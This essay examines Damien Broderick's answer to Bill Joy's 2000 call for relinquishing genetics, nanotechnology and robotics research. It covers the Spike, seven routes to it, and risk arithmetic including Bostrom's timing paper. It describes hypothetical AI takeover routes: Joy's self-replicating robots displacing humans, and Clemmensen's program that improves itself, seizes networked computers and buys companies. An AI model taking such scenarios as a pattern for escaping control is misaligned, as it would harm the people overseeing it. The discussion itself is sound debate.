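# Damien Broderick's response to Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

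## Joy's warning and the texts in which Broderick answered it

In March 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay proposing that people give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the results could destroy humanity. The Australian writer Damien Broderick (1944–2025) had described the same technologies to general readers three years earlier in his book *The Spike*. He answered Joy within weeks in a paper for a symposium in Perth, arguing that people could delay these technologies but not stop them, and that the risks were worth taking. He repeated this argument at the end of the 2001 edition of *The Spike* and returned to it in a novel, *Transcension* (2002). No reply from Joy has been found.

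Joy was respected in the industry he was criticising. At Berkeley he wrote the text editor vi and developed a widely used version of the Unix operating system. He then co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and became its chief scientist. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay for The New York Times, noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

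### How Joy reached relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would soon become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction. The following summer a physicist friend, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules do the work of transistors, had become practical. Until then Joy had expected the exponential improvement of computer chips to reach physical limits around 2010. He now expected it to continue for another thirty years. This forecast, on which much of the essay's urgency depends, meant machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and enough computing power for an intelligent robot by 2030.

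Joy's argument begins with self-replication, the ability of a machine or organism to copy itself. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including artificial intelligence) under the initials GNR because he thought all three would have this ability. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many." A single replicator might therefore do as much damage as a large number of ordinary weapons. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable machines or bring down a network, and he feared the same process in the physical world.

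Joy feared a different disaster in each field. In genetics, it was an engineered plague that killed selectively. In robotics, he thought it a small step from one intelligent machine to a species of them that could make improved copies of themselves and perhaps displace human beings. In nanotechnology, the danger came from assemblers, tiny machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined in *Engines of Creation* and that would build objects atom by atom. Joy cited a prediction from *Unbounding the Future*, a later book that Drexler co-wrote, that assemblers could make any product for no more than the cost of wood. But an assembler that could also build assemblers might escape and multiply. Drexler himself described artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a prospect that nanotechnologists nicknamed "gray goo".

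Joy then argued that GNR would allow a small group or a single person to cause a catastrophe, by malice or by accident, because it would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. He added that companies were developing the new technologies for sale, whereas governments had developed most of the twentieth century's worst weapons in their own laboratories. The wider access to destructive power arguably matters more to his argument than self-replication does. If only states could build a dangerous replicator, the problem would be hard but familiar, and there would be only a few governments to bargain with.

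Joy did not expect a clear moment at which a sensible person would refuse to go on. He thought each advance was reasonable on its own, and he hoped for new treatments for most diseases, but together the advances would bring great power and great danger. The final step might also be small. The first atomic test was a huge and visible undertaking, but a breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal. Society would therefore have to decide whether to go on before anyone had proof of harm.

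Joy had no estimate of his own for the risk of human extinction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". He found neither encouraging. He considered emigrating into space, but that would abandon most people on Earth, and the danger might follow the emigrants. He also considered Drexler's proposal for a shield of nanomachines that would defend the biosphere like an immune system, but thought the shield could attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic course he could see was relinquishment, by which he meant that people should hold back any technology whose dangers were too great, and do so by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

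Joy never listed what should be given up, and his essay can be read as a modest proposal or a drastic one. He thought golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, and he said his main worry about genetic engineering was the narrower one of a plague. These remarks suggest a ban on a few capabilities. But his definition covers knowledge as well as devices, and knowledge of how to make a vaccine overlaps a good deal with knowledge of how to make a disease. He hoped humanity might agree on where it wanted to go and work out from there what to give up.

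Joy thought enforcement would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with inspectors examining computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would resist disclosing their secrets, so he suggested offering them new forms of intellectual property protection in exchange. He expected some loss of privacy and freedom of action. Scientists and engineers would also have to adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and report violations even at high personal cost.

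Joy's proposal for verification is in tension with the rest of his case, because the less a dangerous project needs beyond knowledge, the less an inspector has to find, and Joy himself wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied. Within days, the British technology site The Register wrote in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) that the verification scheme "does not seem to be very practical", though the idea about intellectual property interested the writer. Joy himself told Markoff in a telephone interview that he doubted whether anyone could rein in these developments in the commercial world. That is a large concession, since he said the work was going on there.

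Joy drew his precedents from twentieth-century weapons, and he used the atomic bomb as a warning. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, began out of fear that Hitler would build one first, but it continued after Germany's defeat, which Joy attributed mainly to momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic work to the United Nations, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Joy's hopeful example was biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them because it reasoned that they took enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. The conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed.

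The biological case fits better, because it raised the same worry that Joy had about GNR, that others could easily copy the technology. But in that case a government closed its own weapons programme, whose product had no customers. Joy conceded that the military and commercial uses of GNR would not separate neatly, as those of nuclear technology more or less had. His example shows that a state can renounce a weapon it controls. It is much weaker evidence that competing firms in many countries would renounce research that promised cures and profits.

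Near the end of the essay, Joy questioned the "near immortality" that Kurzweil expected from merging with machines. He doubted that it was the most desirable utopia and thought that pursuing it would raise the risk of extinction. This part of the essay is the closest to Broderick's own work, since his previous popular science book, *The Last Mortal Generation* (1999), was about the prospect of greatly extended youthful life.

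### Broderick and the Spike

Broderick, who was not an engineer, had been publishing science fiction since the 1960s. His novel *The Judas Mandala* (1982) is credited with the first use of the term "virtual reality" in science fiction. His doctorate, from Deakin University, compared how scientific, literary and science-fictional texts work. He also wrote regularly to the email list of the extropians, a transhumanist group organised around the Extropy Institute. Transhumanists believe that everyone should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death.

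In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Broderick (1996) told this list that he was about halfway through a book on the singularity and meant to call it *The Spike*. He explained that the name was shorter than the usual term and easier on readers without physics or mathematics. He expected the book to be among the first to bring these ideas to a general audience. It came out in Australia in 1997, and he continued to promote its ideas afterwards. In *Re: Spiketalk*, he told the list about a panel with the physicist Paul Davies, where the audience directed most of its questions to Broderick, and about an article on the Spike and nanotechnology that he had placed in *Eureka Street*, a Jesuit magazine.

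The singularity, or Spike, is a period of change so fast that nobody living before it can predict what comes after. Broderick took the idea from Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and novelist. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) retells a lecture that Vinge gave in San Diego in 1995. Vinge imagined that engineers build a machine as intelligent as a person, and that the machine takes over its own development. If its speed and memory double every eighteen months or faster, it will soon be far more intelligent than any person. Vinge asked what you would build five months after that, or what the machine would build. People cannot predict beyond this point because something more intelligent than they are would be making the important decisions. Vinge expected this to happen by about 2025 or 2030.

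Some scientists thought such a machine would never exist. The mathematician Roger Penrose argued that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics in living neurons that ordinary computers cannot reproduce. Vinge replied that if neurons use some physical effect, engineers can learn to use it too, perhaps a few decades later.

Broderick was more skeptical than his subject might suggest. He warned that trends become less reliable the further one projects them, and he rated ideas on a joking "bogosity" scale, on which the Flat Earth theory scored ten. He gave a five to both near-term nanotechnology and the rising curve towards superhuman intelligence. He cited the growth of the largest known prime number, from 79 digits in 1951 to 378,632 in 1996 and more than two million in June 1999, to show that computing power was still accelerating. But as he mentions himself, the late jump owed a good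 deal to a project that pooled volunteers' computers over the internet. This weakens the evidence, because pooling more computers doesn't make each one faster.

Molecular nanotechnology was also a large part of the book. Broderick called a household machine that would assemble goods from molecules a "mint". On its page for the revised edition of *The Spike*, Macmillan promises food and building materials assembled on demand from microscopic components, and effective immortality through repairing the body or copying the mind into a machine. The page also includes the opening of the first chapter, a 1984 line by the novelist Thomas Pynchon about the research curves of artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics, three fields close to Joy's GNR.

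Joy and Broderick agreed on a great deal. Both had read Drexler, and both took seriously the prospect of machines with human-level intelligence by about 2030. The Register doubted that a robotic world was possible in current readers' lifetimes, if at all, and anyone who shares that doubt can dismiss Joy's essay without arguing about relinquishment. Broderick could not do that without giving up most of his own book.

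### What Broderick wrote, and when

Joy first made his case in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 2 October 1999. Because of an agreement with Wired, the talk did not appear in print until the following spring, as Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. Wired ran the expanded version as the cover story of its April issue, which went on sale on Monday 13 March 2000. The same day, Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, told the extropians' list that the magazine was on the racks, though not yet online, and that the article was thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian".

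Broderick's first known remarks on Joy are in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (Broderick, 2000), a message to the list dated 4 April 2000. An Australian current affairs programme had just interviewed Joy by satellite, along with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Broderick found Joy articulate and impressively impassive, admired his suit and wondered about his hair. He also complained, with some humour, that the same people had declined to interview *him* about these ideas three years earlier, when he was promoting *The Spike*. The post is good evidence that he was following Joy's publicity and was a little stung by it, but he didn't mention relinquishment or say what he thought of Joy's argument.

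Broderick's direct answer to Joy is "Tearing Toward the Spike", a paper he gave at the Perth symposium in the northern spring of 2000. In it he quotes Joy once, replies in a single sentence, and then argues at length for his own view of what is coming. Most of what could be called his response therefore comes from that longer argument, which he did not frame as a point-by-point rebuttal. The 1997 edition of *The Spike* predates Joy's essay, so it can show only what Broderick already believed.

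In May 2000, Joy and Broderick may well have been in the same room at a weekend gathering in Palo Alto on the theme "Confronting Singularity". It was held by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started to prepare society for nanotechnology. The programme, Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), included a session on whether to embrace technological advances or relinquish some of them. Joy is pictured in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). In *extropian sociality*, Broderick (2000) thanked the friend who had flown him halfway around the world for the event and named several people he had met there, but not Joy. There is no known account of a conversation between the two.

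The revised *Spike*, from the American publisher Forge, had reached readers by late January 2001. When a list member asked what was new in it, Broderick (2001) replied in *Re: The Spike* that he had made the opening easier for general readers and updated as many of the technological examples as he could, because he had written the original in 1996. The largest change was a long closing chapter summarising various thinkers' predictions of how and when a singularity would occur, ending with the young AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He did not mention Joy in describing it.

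The Perth paper went online in May 2001 with a note that it was an abbreviated version of that chapter. Shortening a text usually means rewording it too, so the paper is a sound guide to the chapter's argument but a less reliable one to its exact words.

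## Broderick's argument that the technologies could be delayed but not stopped

In "Tearing Toward the Spike", Broderick described five possible futures in which no Spike occurs, all of which he thought improbable, and seven routes by which the Spike might arrive. He therefore argued that people could only delay the technologies, because anyone who wanted to stop them would have to close all seven routes and keep them closed.

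### Five futures without a Spike

Catastrophe is the simplest of the five, because a disaster destroys the civilisation that would have done the research. Environmental decline does much the same more slowly. Joy would hardly have called catastrophe improbable, but it might only postpone the Spike. Broderick mentions a novel in which Vinge used a plague war at the turn of the millennium to delay progress, and the singularity still came shortly after 2210.

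Broderick also considers a future in which technology keeps improving at the familiar pace and nothing breaks down. Official forecasters of the 1990s tended to assume this. He cites a year-long US Air Force study of what the world might be like in 2025, released in June 1996, which involved more than two hundred people and produced a 3,300-page report. Its six scenarios included a dominant China and a world run by multinational companies. Broderick thought it timid that even the most technological scenario went no further than powerful computers, artificial organs and virtual reality.

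AI might also stall at the human level. That would require a barrier at about the level evolution happened to reach, and it isn't obvious why there should be one.

The last of the five, suppression by security states, is the closest to relinquishment, although Joy hoped to rely more on agreement and professional conscience than on police power. Kurzweil doubted that agreement and conscience could work without police power. According to a newspaper report excerpted by the Foresight Institute, he said at a Carnegie Mellon debate that preventing what Joy feared would mean stopping all technological development, probably through militaristic state control.

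Broderick considered these futures improbable unless a "Luddite demagogue" forced them on the world. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. This condition fits suppression, and perhaps slow change, better than the other futures, since a plague could happen without a demagogue.

### Seven routes to the Spike

Self-improving AI is the route Vinge described in San Diego. People with augmented brains would start the same process of self-improvement if their implants or links to computers made them clever enough to design better ones.

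Uploading means copying a person's brain into a computer and running it as a program, which could then think faster as computers improved. Broderick later gave figures that suggest how far off uploading was. In *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick 2014), a collection he co-edited, he wrote that a Japanese supercomputer had needed 40 minutes to simulate 1 percent of one second of human brain activity. To keep up with a real brain, it would have to be about a quarter of a million times as powerful, which would take roughly thirty years if computing power doubled every eighteen months.

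Broderick borrowed the networked route from the systems expert Dan Clemmensen, who imagined a student who, at two in the morning, connects a decision-support program to a store of knowledge about software. The student uses the program to improve itself, then to take over the other computers in the dormitory, then the campus, and by six o'clock the whole web. By the close of trading he owns controlling interests in several companies. Broderick remarked that this sounded less like a superintelligent machine than an ordinary person with a powerful tool. The economist Robin Hanson called the idea wishful thinking, since people had been connecting computers to the internet for years without any such takeoff.

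Nanotechnology would bring the Spike through assemblers, which could build much better computers. Biotechnology would bring it by rewriting human DNA so that people lived longer and perhaps thought better. Yudkowsky's plan, the seventh route, was to build the singularity deliberately instead of waiting for it to emerge from other people's work. (He now wants such work banned.) Counting his plan as a separate route is odd, since it differs from self-improving AI mainly in the builder's intentions.

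### What would keep research going

Broderick expected profit and curiosity to drive this research. Falling computing costs would make each project easier than the last, and when one technique reached its limits, engineers would find another. He took this last point from Vinge, who told his San Diego audience that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens, and the overall trend continues only because a new curve begins as an old one ends. Broderick still held this view in 2012, when he wrote of a series of such curves, "each supplanting the one before it as it flattens out". The forum post *Damien Broderick paper* quotes the paper in which he wrote this.

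Broderick knew this reasoning had a weakness. The smooth curve comes from fitting a line to a series of separate inventions, and nothing guarantees the next one. With so much money and so many trained people in the field, he expected a further advance, "assuming there is one and they can find it". This is a large assumption, because funding can't guarantee either condition.

Cheaper computing may not be enough either. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (2000), to which Broderick also contributed, Alexander Chislenko pointed out that giving a program with the intelligence of a small insect a million times the speed and memory yields only a lot of very fast insects. Further progress would require better design methods, which people might have to invent at human speed.

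In *Models of Technological Singularity* (2013), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg defended such forecasts against critics who dismiss them all as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want. Nobody accuses demographers of biological determinism for modelling a population without modelling each couple's decisions. Technological trends can be stable in the same way, because they result from so many choices that the differences average out. The comparison only partly supports Broderick's argument, because governments do sometimes try to change birth rates.

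In *Don't Count Society Out*, the computer scientist John Seely Brown and the social theorist Paul Duguid (2001) made the more basic complaint that most technological prophecy overlooks the social setting, which can make technology's course seem unavoidable. They were answering Joy, but the complaint applies at least as well to Broderick. The novelist David Brin, who thought a singularity quite likely, said in the 2000 discussion that most human cultures had vigorously repressed individualism and progress because these threatened the ruling classes. If Brin was right, a society that rewards inventors is the exception, and Broderick was assuming that it would last.

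### Blackford's objection

Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and literary critic, objected that people often leave feasible projects undone, even some that are widely desired. His example was a crewed mission to Mars. Engineers had known for decades roughly how to attempt one, but nobody had paid for it.

Broderick replied that AI and nanotechnology pay their developers right away. A Mars mission costs a fortune before it returns anything, and most of what it returns is knowledge and prestige. But a company that makes a slightly better program can sell it this year and use the proceeds to make the next one. Development can therefore continue without any government committing itself to a distant goal or any firm wanting a Spike.

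This is a good answer for AI but a much weaker one for nanotechnology, because a partly developed assembler is not obviously worth anything. Chemists and chipmakers earn money from working at very small scales, but that work need not lead to an assembler. If saleable products require different research, profit will draw researchers away from the assembler, leaving it in the same position as the Mars mission.

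Broderick also doubted that anyone could keep cheap assemblers from the public once they existed. An assembler that can build another is hard to ration, since copies of a single leaked machine can supply a neighbourhood and then a city. Joy feared this ability to self-copy, and saw it as a reason to act before anyone built the first machine. The difficulty of recalling self-copying machines is little evidence of whether people could have prevented their invention, and it makes prevention look more urgent.

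### How much safety there is in seven routes

A simple calculation, which is not Broderick's, illustrates why the number of routes matters a great deal to his case. Suppose that any one of the seven routes is enough, that they are independent, and that each has a 0.9 probability of being blocked, whether by law or by technical failure. The probability that all seven are blocked is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48. The Spike is therefore slightly more likely than not, even though each route alone is unlikely to succeed. If each route's probability of being blocked is 0.7, the probability that all seven are blocked drops to about 0.08.

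Arguments about the singularity often depend on a series of steps that must all succeed. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen breaks Vinge's version into such steps: people build a computer of at least human intelligence, it rapidly and repeatedly improves itself, and the result transforms the world beyond recognition. Doubt about any step lowers the estimated probability of a singularity, whereas each alternative route Broderick lists raises it. But each route has steps of its own, and several routes share the same ones. If intelligence is hard to improve past a certain point, then self-improving AI, Yudkowsky's plan and the networked intelligence will probably all fail.

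Advanced chips are a more practical shared bottleneck. Very few companies can make them, and at least five of the routes need a great deal of computing. Suppose that controls on chips have a 0.7 probability of blocking those five together, and that nanotechnology and biotechnology each still have an independent 0.7 probability of being blocked. Blocking every route then requires three independent successes instead of seven, and the probability of this is about 0.34, four times the earlier figure. If nanotechnology and biotechnology also turn out to depend on AI, the probability rises to 0.7.

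Some of the seven routes may depend on others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the 2000 discussion that nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress but no singularity, because designing complex machines atom by atom would still be enormously difficult. Broderick acknowledged that advanced AI might instead need nanotechnology or a thorough command of biology. In either case, there would be fewer than seven separate routes.

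Bostrom also expected either technology to lead fairly soon to the other, since a superintelligence could work out how to build assemblers and assemblers could build very powerful computers. A control on chips would therefore fail if somebody reached nanotechnology first. It would also weaken over time, because as AI methods improve, a given result needs fewer chips. Broderick made a similar point about brain simulation in 2014, noting that scientists might learn to do it on less powerful computers than the raw figures implied. So the bottleneck makes a long delay more plausible than his list of routes suggests, but it doesn't show that anyone could make the delay permanent.

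### Whether delay would have been enough for Joy

Broderick conceded that religious opposition or moratoriums might delay the Spike. Together with his remark about the demagogue, this amounts to saying that the technologies would arrive unless people used political power to prevent them. He seems not to have noticed that Joy could have agreed, since Joy was asking people to do just that, with the biological weapons treaty as his precedent. The phrase "Luddite demagogue" expresses Broderick's opinion of such a politician but is not evidence that one would fail.

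To disagree with Joy about feasibility, Broderick needed the stronger claim that a determined political effort to stop the technologies would soon break down. That claim has some support, because a country that held back would lose profits to others, and a ban on one line of research would push people into another. But these are reasons to expect difficulty with enforcement, which Joy also expected.

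Broderick also wrote as if people could influence the outcome. In his contribution to the 2000 discussion, he called for hard thinking and public debate about the Spike. He warned that people who put this off because the subject seemed frightening or silly would "lose the chance to keep our hands on the reins". He laughed at the metaphor as old-fashioned, but it suggests slowing the Spike as well as steering it. He also quoted Sandberg's warning that treating the Spike as destiny makes people feel helpless.

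The value of any delay would depend on how people used it. Glenn Reynolds, a board member of the Foresight Institute, suggested in a reply to Joy that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have the advantage early on, and that the world's problem might be too little technology rather than too much. If he is right, defences need to come first or catch up quickly, so a moratorium would help if it stopped weapons research and let defensive work continue. Stopping both would only postpone the dangerous period, unless governments used the time to improve their institutions.

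Clemmensen argued that if progress is exponential or faster, most of the change needed for a singularity will happen in the last year before it. Broderick found this persuasive, though he called Clemmensen's own date for the singularity preposterous. If the argument is right, waiting for clear signs before acting is a problem, because the clearest signs would come when almost no time was left. Joy had reached a similar conclusion from the suddenness of cloning.

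### The forecasts and late 2026

In 2000, Broderick expected a visible run-up to the Spike within ten to twenty years, and everything to be in question by 2030 or 2050. He was fairly cautious about the near term, writing in the discussion of Vinge that the world would not enter a singularity within a decade. Clemmensen had set a deadline of 1 May 2006 for his self-improving network, and it passed without incident. By 2014 Broderick was vaguer, and thought machines would probably match and pass the highest human abilities in the next 25 to 100 years, or between 2039 and 2114. In the same book, Blackford noted that predictions about AI had a poor record and that experts had done hardly better than anyone else.

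On AI, the earlier forecast now looks better than the later one. By late 2026 AI systems can do long programming jobs on their own, have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, and carry out a growing share of the research used to build their successors. This is a visible run-up, although no machine is yet in sole charge of its own development. It became obvious to most people perhaps a few years later than Broderick said, and the date of 2030 is still ahead.

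The idea of one curve replacing another has also held up quite well. On the podcast StarTalk, the science writer Adam Becker and the hosts discuss why Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has already run into physical and economic limits. AI kept improving anyway, as developers used far more chips at once and found better ways to train their models.

No general nanotechnology assembler exists, nor anything like a household mint, and nobody has uploaded a human mind. Bostrom's expectation that superintelligence would soon produce nanotechnology remains untested. Nearly all the progress has been on the routes that involve AI, which makes controlling chips a more serious option than it would be if all seven routes were advancing together.

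None of this settles whether Joy's proposal could have worked. No major government tried to halt AI during this quarter of a century, so its progress shows how strong the incentives were, but not whether AI would have advanced under a ban. Assemblers did not appear over the same period, though they weren't banned either, and people still haven't gone to Mars.

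## Broderick's argument that the risks were worth taking

In the Perth paper, Broderick wrote of Joy, "He is right to be concerned, but I believe the risks are worth taking." This judgment matters because Broderick had conceded that people could delay the Spike, even if they couldn't stop it. They would therefore have to decide whether putting off a dangerous technology for ten or twenty years was worth what they would lose by waiting.

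Broderick agreed with Joy that the dangers were considerable. He thought nanotechnology could do terrible harm if "crackpots or statesmen" got hold of it, a wider worry than Joy's, since Joy wrote mainly about small groups and lone individuals. He also thought nobody could guess the motives of a superintelligence. This admission makes it hard to defend his verdict that the risks were worth taking, which requires some idea of how likely the bad outcome is. Broderick gave no probabilities, and if nobody can predict what comes after the Spike, its benefits are as uncertain as its dangers.

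Broderick hoped for an end to ageing, plenty for the poor and cleaner industry. The last two depended largely on nanotechnology, because a mint, which would build goods from molecules, would need little labour and might leave little waste. He expected the gains to spread. In "Trans and Post", an essay from his book *Ferocious Minds* (2005) that he adapted for More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), he recalled that his parents had raised six children in comparative poverty, while he now sat at a big computer screen with a microwaved drink. Sandberg gave a better example in the discussion of Vinge's singularity that Broderick also joined. Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich owned one, but a sizeable share of the population soon did. Sandberg added, however, that how fast inventions spread has to be compared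 with how fast new ones appear. In a Spike, new ones would appear very fast.

### The last mortal generation

Ending ageing seems to have mattered most to Broderick. In a 1999 radio interview, which Ramona Koval republished after his death as *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist*, he said he had probably started thinking about it when he was twelve. It seemed to him "a terrible shame that people got old and worn out". He argued for a technological solution in his twenties and thirties, when people thought the idea odd, but did not imagine that it might come in his own lifetime. By 1999 he thought it might, and he set out the case in *The Last Mortal Generation*. New Scientist called the book a "determinedly cheerful survey of death", in a notice that Burkhead (1999) copied to the extropians' list in *Damien Broderick's new book*.

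On 26 March 2000, thirteen days after Joy's essay went on sale, Broderick told the list that he agreed with spending heavily to get rid of death "as fast as possible". He then quoted the end of his book, where he asks readers to fund the research and make the overthrow of "routine human mortality" the great task of their time. He didn't mention Joy, but his position was close to the opposite of the relinquishment Joy had called for.

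The scientific evidence for extending human life was thin. In "Trans and Post", Broderick cited the geneticist Cynthia Kenyon. Researchers in her field had produced nematode worms that lived up to seven times as long as normal ones, and she thought it very likely that the same basic system controlled ageing in humans. Broderick conceded that nobody had yet extended a human life beyond about 120 years. In 2001 he remarked that life-extending technology would have to arrive by about 2025 to do him any good. He died in April 2025, aged 80, when no treatment could stop ageing.

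The prospect of immortality alarmed some scientists. In January 2000, Broderick came across a broadcast by Alan Kerr, an emeritus professor of plant pathology in Adelaide, who said *The Last Mortal Generation* had "scared me witless". Kerr asked listeners to consider what it would do to society and the environment if people became immortal. He wondered why environmentalists didn't attack this "potentially horrifying area of science" and leave genetically modified crops alone. Yet he had just dismissed their call for a five-year moratorium on those crops as "mere humbug", arguing that nobody can prove something will never cause harm.

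Broderick responded on the list by posting Kerr's words under the heading "a cute little bit of scientific wisdom" and letting readers draw their own conclusions. Kerr was inconsistent, since he recommended for someone else's field the treatment he thought unscientific in his own. Another member, Robert Bradbury, complained in reply that environmentalists would now go after life-extension researchers.

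But Kerr's question was fair, and Broderick had thought about at least part of it. In the interview, Koval reminded him that he had speculated about overpopulation and that sterilisation, voluntary or compulsory, might be a condition of immortality. Broderick didn't dispute this. Compulsory sterilisation would be hard to reconcile with transhumanist ideas of freedom.

### What a year's delay would cost

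If the new technologies would end ageing, the deaths that occur during a delay count against relinquishment. Max More also attacked Joy's proposal on ethical grounds, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The number of deaths during a delay is fairly easy to estimate, though the following reconstruction is not Broderick's.

About 0.9 percent of humanity died each year around 2000. Suppose that the technology would either end death at once for everyone alive or, with probability p, kill them all. Suppose also that waiting a year would lower that probability to q. If people go ahead now, the share of them who can expect to survive is 1 − p. If they wait, it is 0.991 × (1 − q), because 0.9 percent die in the meantime. The two are equal when

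p − q = 0.009 × (1 − q).

When the risk of extinction is small, a one-year delay has to cut it by about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay has to cut it by nearly nine points.

The greater the danger, the smaller the share of it that a delay must remove to be worthwhile. At a risk of about 30 percent, the lower end of the range that Joy took from John Leslie, a year's delay would break even if safety work cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, or a fiftieth. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining danger every year, waiting would be worthwhile for about thirteen years, by which time the risk would be below 8 percent. The true period would be a little shorter, because the people alive at the start would be getting older. A long delay can therefore be worthwhile even on assumptions generous to Broderick, namely that the technology abolishes death overnight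 and that only living people count. His verdict depends heavily on how quickly people could make the technologies safer.

The result changes greatly if future generations count. Suppose that, if humanity survives, a hundred times as many people as were alive in 2000 will be born later, and that each matters as much as a living person. The reduction in risk needed for a year's delay to break even then falls from 0.9 percentage points to less than 0.01. Some philosophers deny that anyone loses by never being born, and on their view the figure remains 0.9. Broderick's world of few births would have fewer future people to count, but the number would have to be very small to make much difference.

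Slow benefits would do little to reduce the number of deaths caused by delay. If ageing ended twenty years after the dangerous technology arrived, delaying the technology by a year would push the end of ageing back to year twenty-one, and roughly a year's worth of people would still miss it. Delay would cause fewer deaths only if something else determined when the cure arrived, such as clinical trials that doctors could run in the meantime. But slow benefits weaken the case for taking the risk at all, because about a sixth of the people exposed to the danger would die before the cure arrived. Partial benefits weaken it further. A technology that prevented only a third of deaths would lower the break-even figure to 0.3 points.

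Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyzed this trade-off much more fully for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, assuming they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

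That number depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would drop to about 33 percent. The number also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, and never launching isn't an option if Broderick is right that the Spike can't be halted. When Bostrom lets people wait for safety to improve, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the danger starts very high and falls slowly. He often favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers could learn fastest from the finished system. He also notes that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Broderick was 56 in the spring of 2000, with a personal deadline of 2025.

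Bostrom's delays are probably too short even for the people he counts. He treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. Using 2.5 percent in the reconstruction above shortens the wait from thirteen years to four.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and notes that if they count, even a very long delay can be best when it lowers the risk of extinction. A preface to the online version warns that anyone deciding on the best timeline overall would have to consider such factors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as a case for speeding up AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

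The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient accepts the risk for himself, whereas a risk of extinction falls equally on people who would refuse it. Broderick could reply that ageing kills people who never agreed to it either, but this doesn't give one group the right to risk everybody else's remaining years.

Bostrom's point that good anti-ageing treatments would let people wait much longer for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive, also counts against Broderick's verdict. Biotechnology might provide the benefit Broderick wanted most without the self-improving machines or assemblers that frightened Joy. Deaths from old age are therefore a strong reason to continue medical research, but a much weaker reason to press on with assemblers unless that research turns out to require them.

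### Debate in place of relinquishment

Broderick proposed informed debate and what he called a "think-ahead program". This is not obviously an alternative to relinquishment, because Joy wanted a debate too, and a real one might end with a decision to stop some of the research. Somebody would then have to enforce that decision.

Broderick is not known to have commented on Joy's essay again. He still preferred debate to bans in "Trans and Post", where he answered two other critics without mentioning Joy. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wanted governments to outlaw radical changes to the human genome. Broderick objected that communities protecting their most cherished values had often protected "ignorance and fearful bigotry". The environmental writer Bill McKibben thought endless life would lose its meaning. Broderick admitted he didn't know McKibben was wrong, but resented the demand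 that "the gate be barred in our faces". He argued that people who found a very long life unbearable could choose to end it.

Broderick feared a future in which only the rich and powerful lived longer, but he thought people would prevent this better by "debating the issues together" than by trying to block the research. He also wanted clean water, immunisation and decent medical care for everyone. These already existed and would have prevented many of the deaths in the 0.9 percent without any risk of a Spike.

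This is a good reply to McKibben, because someone who dislikes the idea of living for a thousand years can decline to, but it doesn't work against Joy, since nobody can opt out of an extinction. The essay comes closest to Joy's worry in a passage on genetic engineering, where Broderick describes a possible off switch. Doctors could add a gene to an embryo with a marker sequence on either side. If the gene caused trouble, the patient could take a pill to activate an enzyme that cuts out everything between the markers and joins the ends. That is a sensible safeguard for a gene inside one person, but stopping an engineered plague or an escaped assembler would require finding and disabling every copy.

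### *Transcension*

Broderick also wrote about relinquishment in fiction. In *TRANSCENSION*, Broderick (2001) told the extropians' list that Tor had bought a novel about a future largely "throttled" by the rules of the "Joyous Relinquishment". The name is probably a pun on Joy's, since it uses his word "relinquishment" and came a year after his essay, though Broderick didn't explain it. He said that Rory Barnes and Barbara Lamar had drafted substantial parts of the book, so its attitudes may not all be his.

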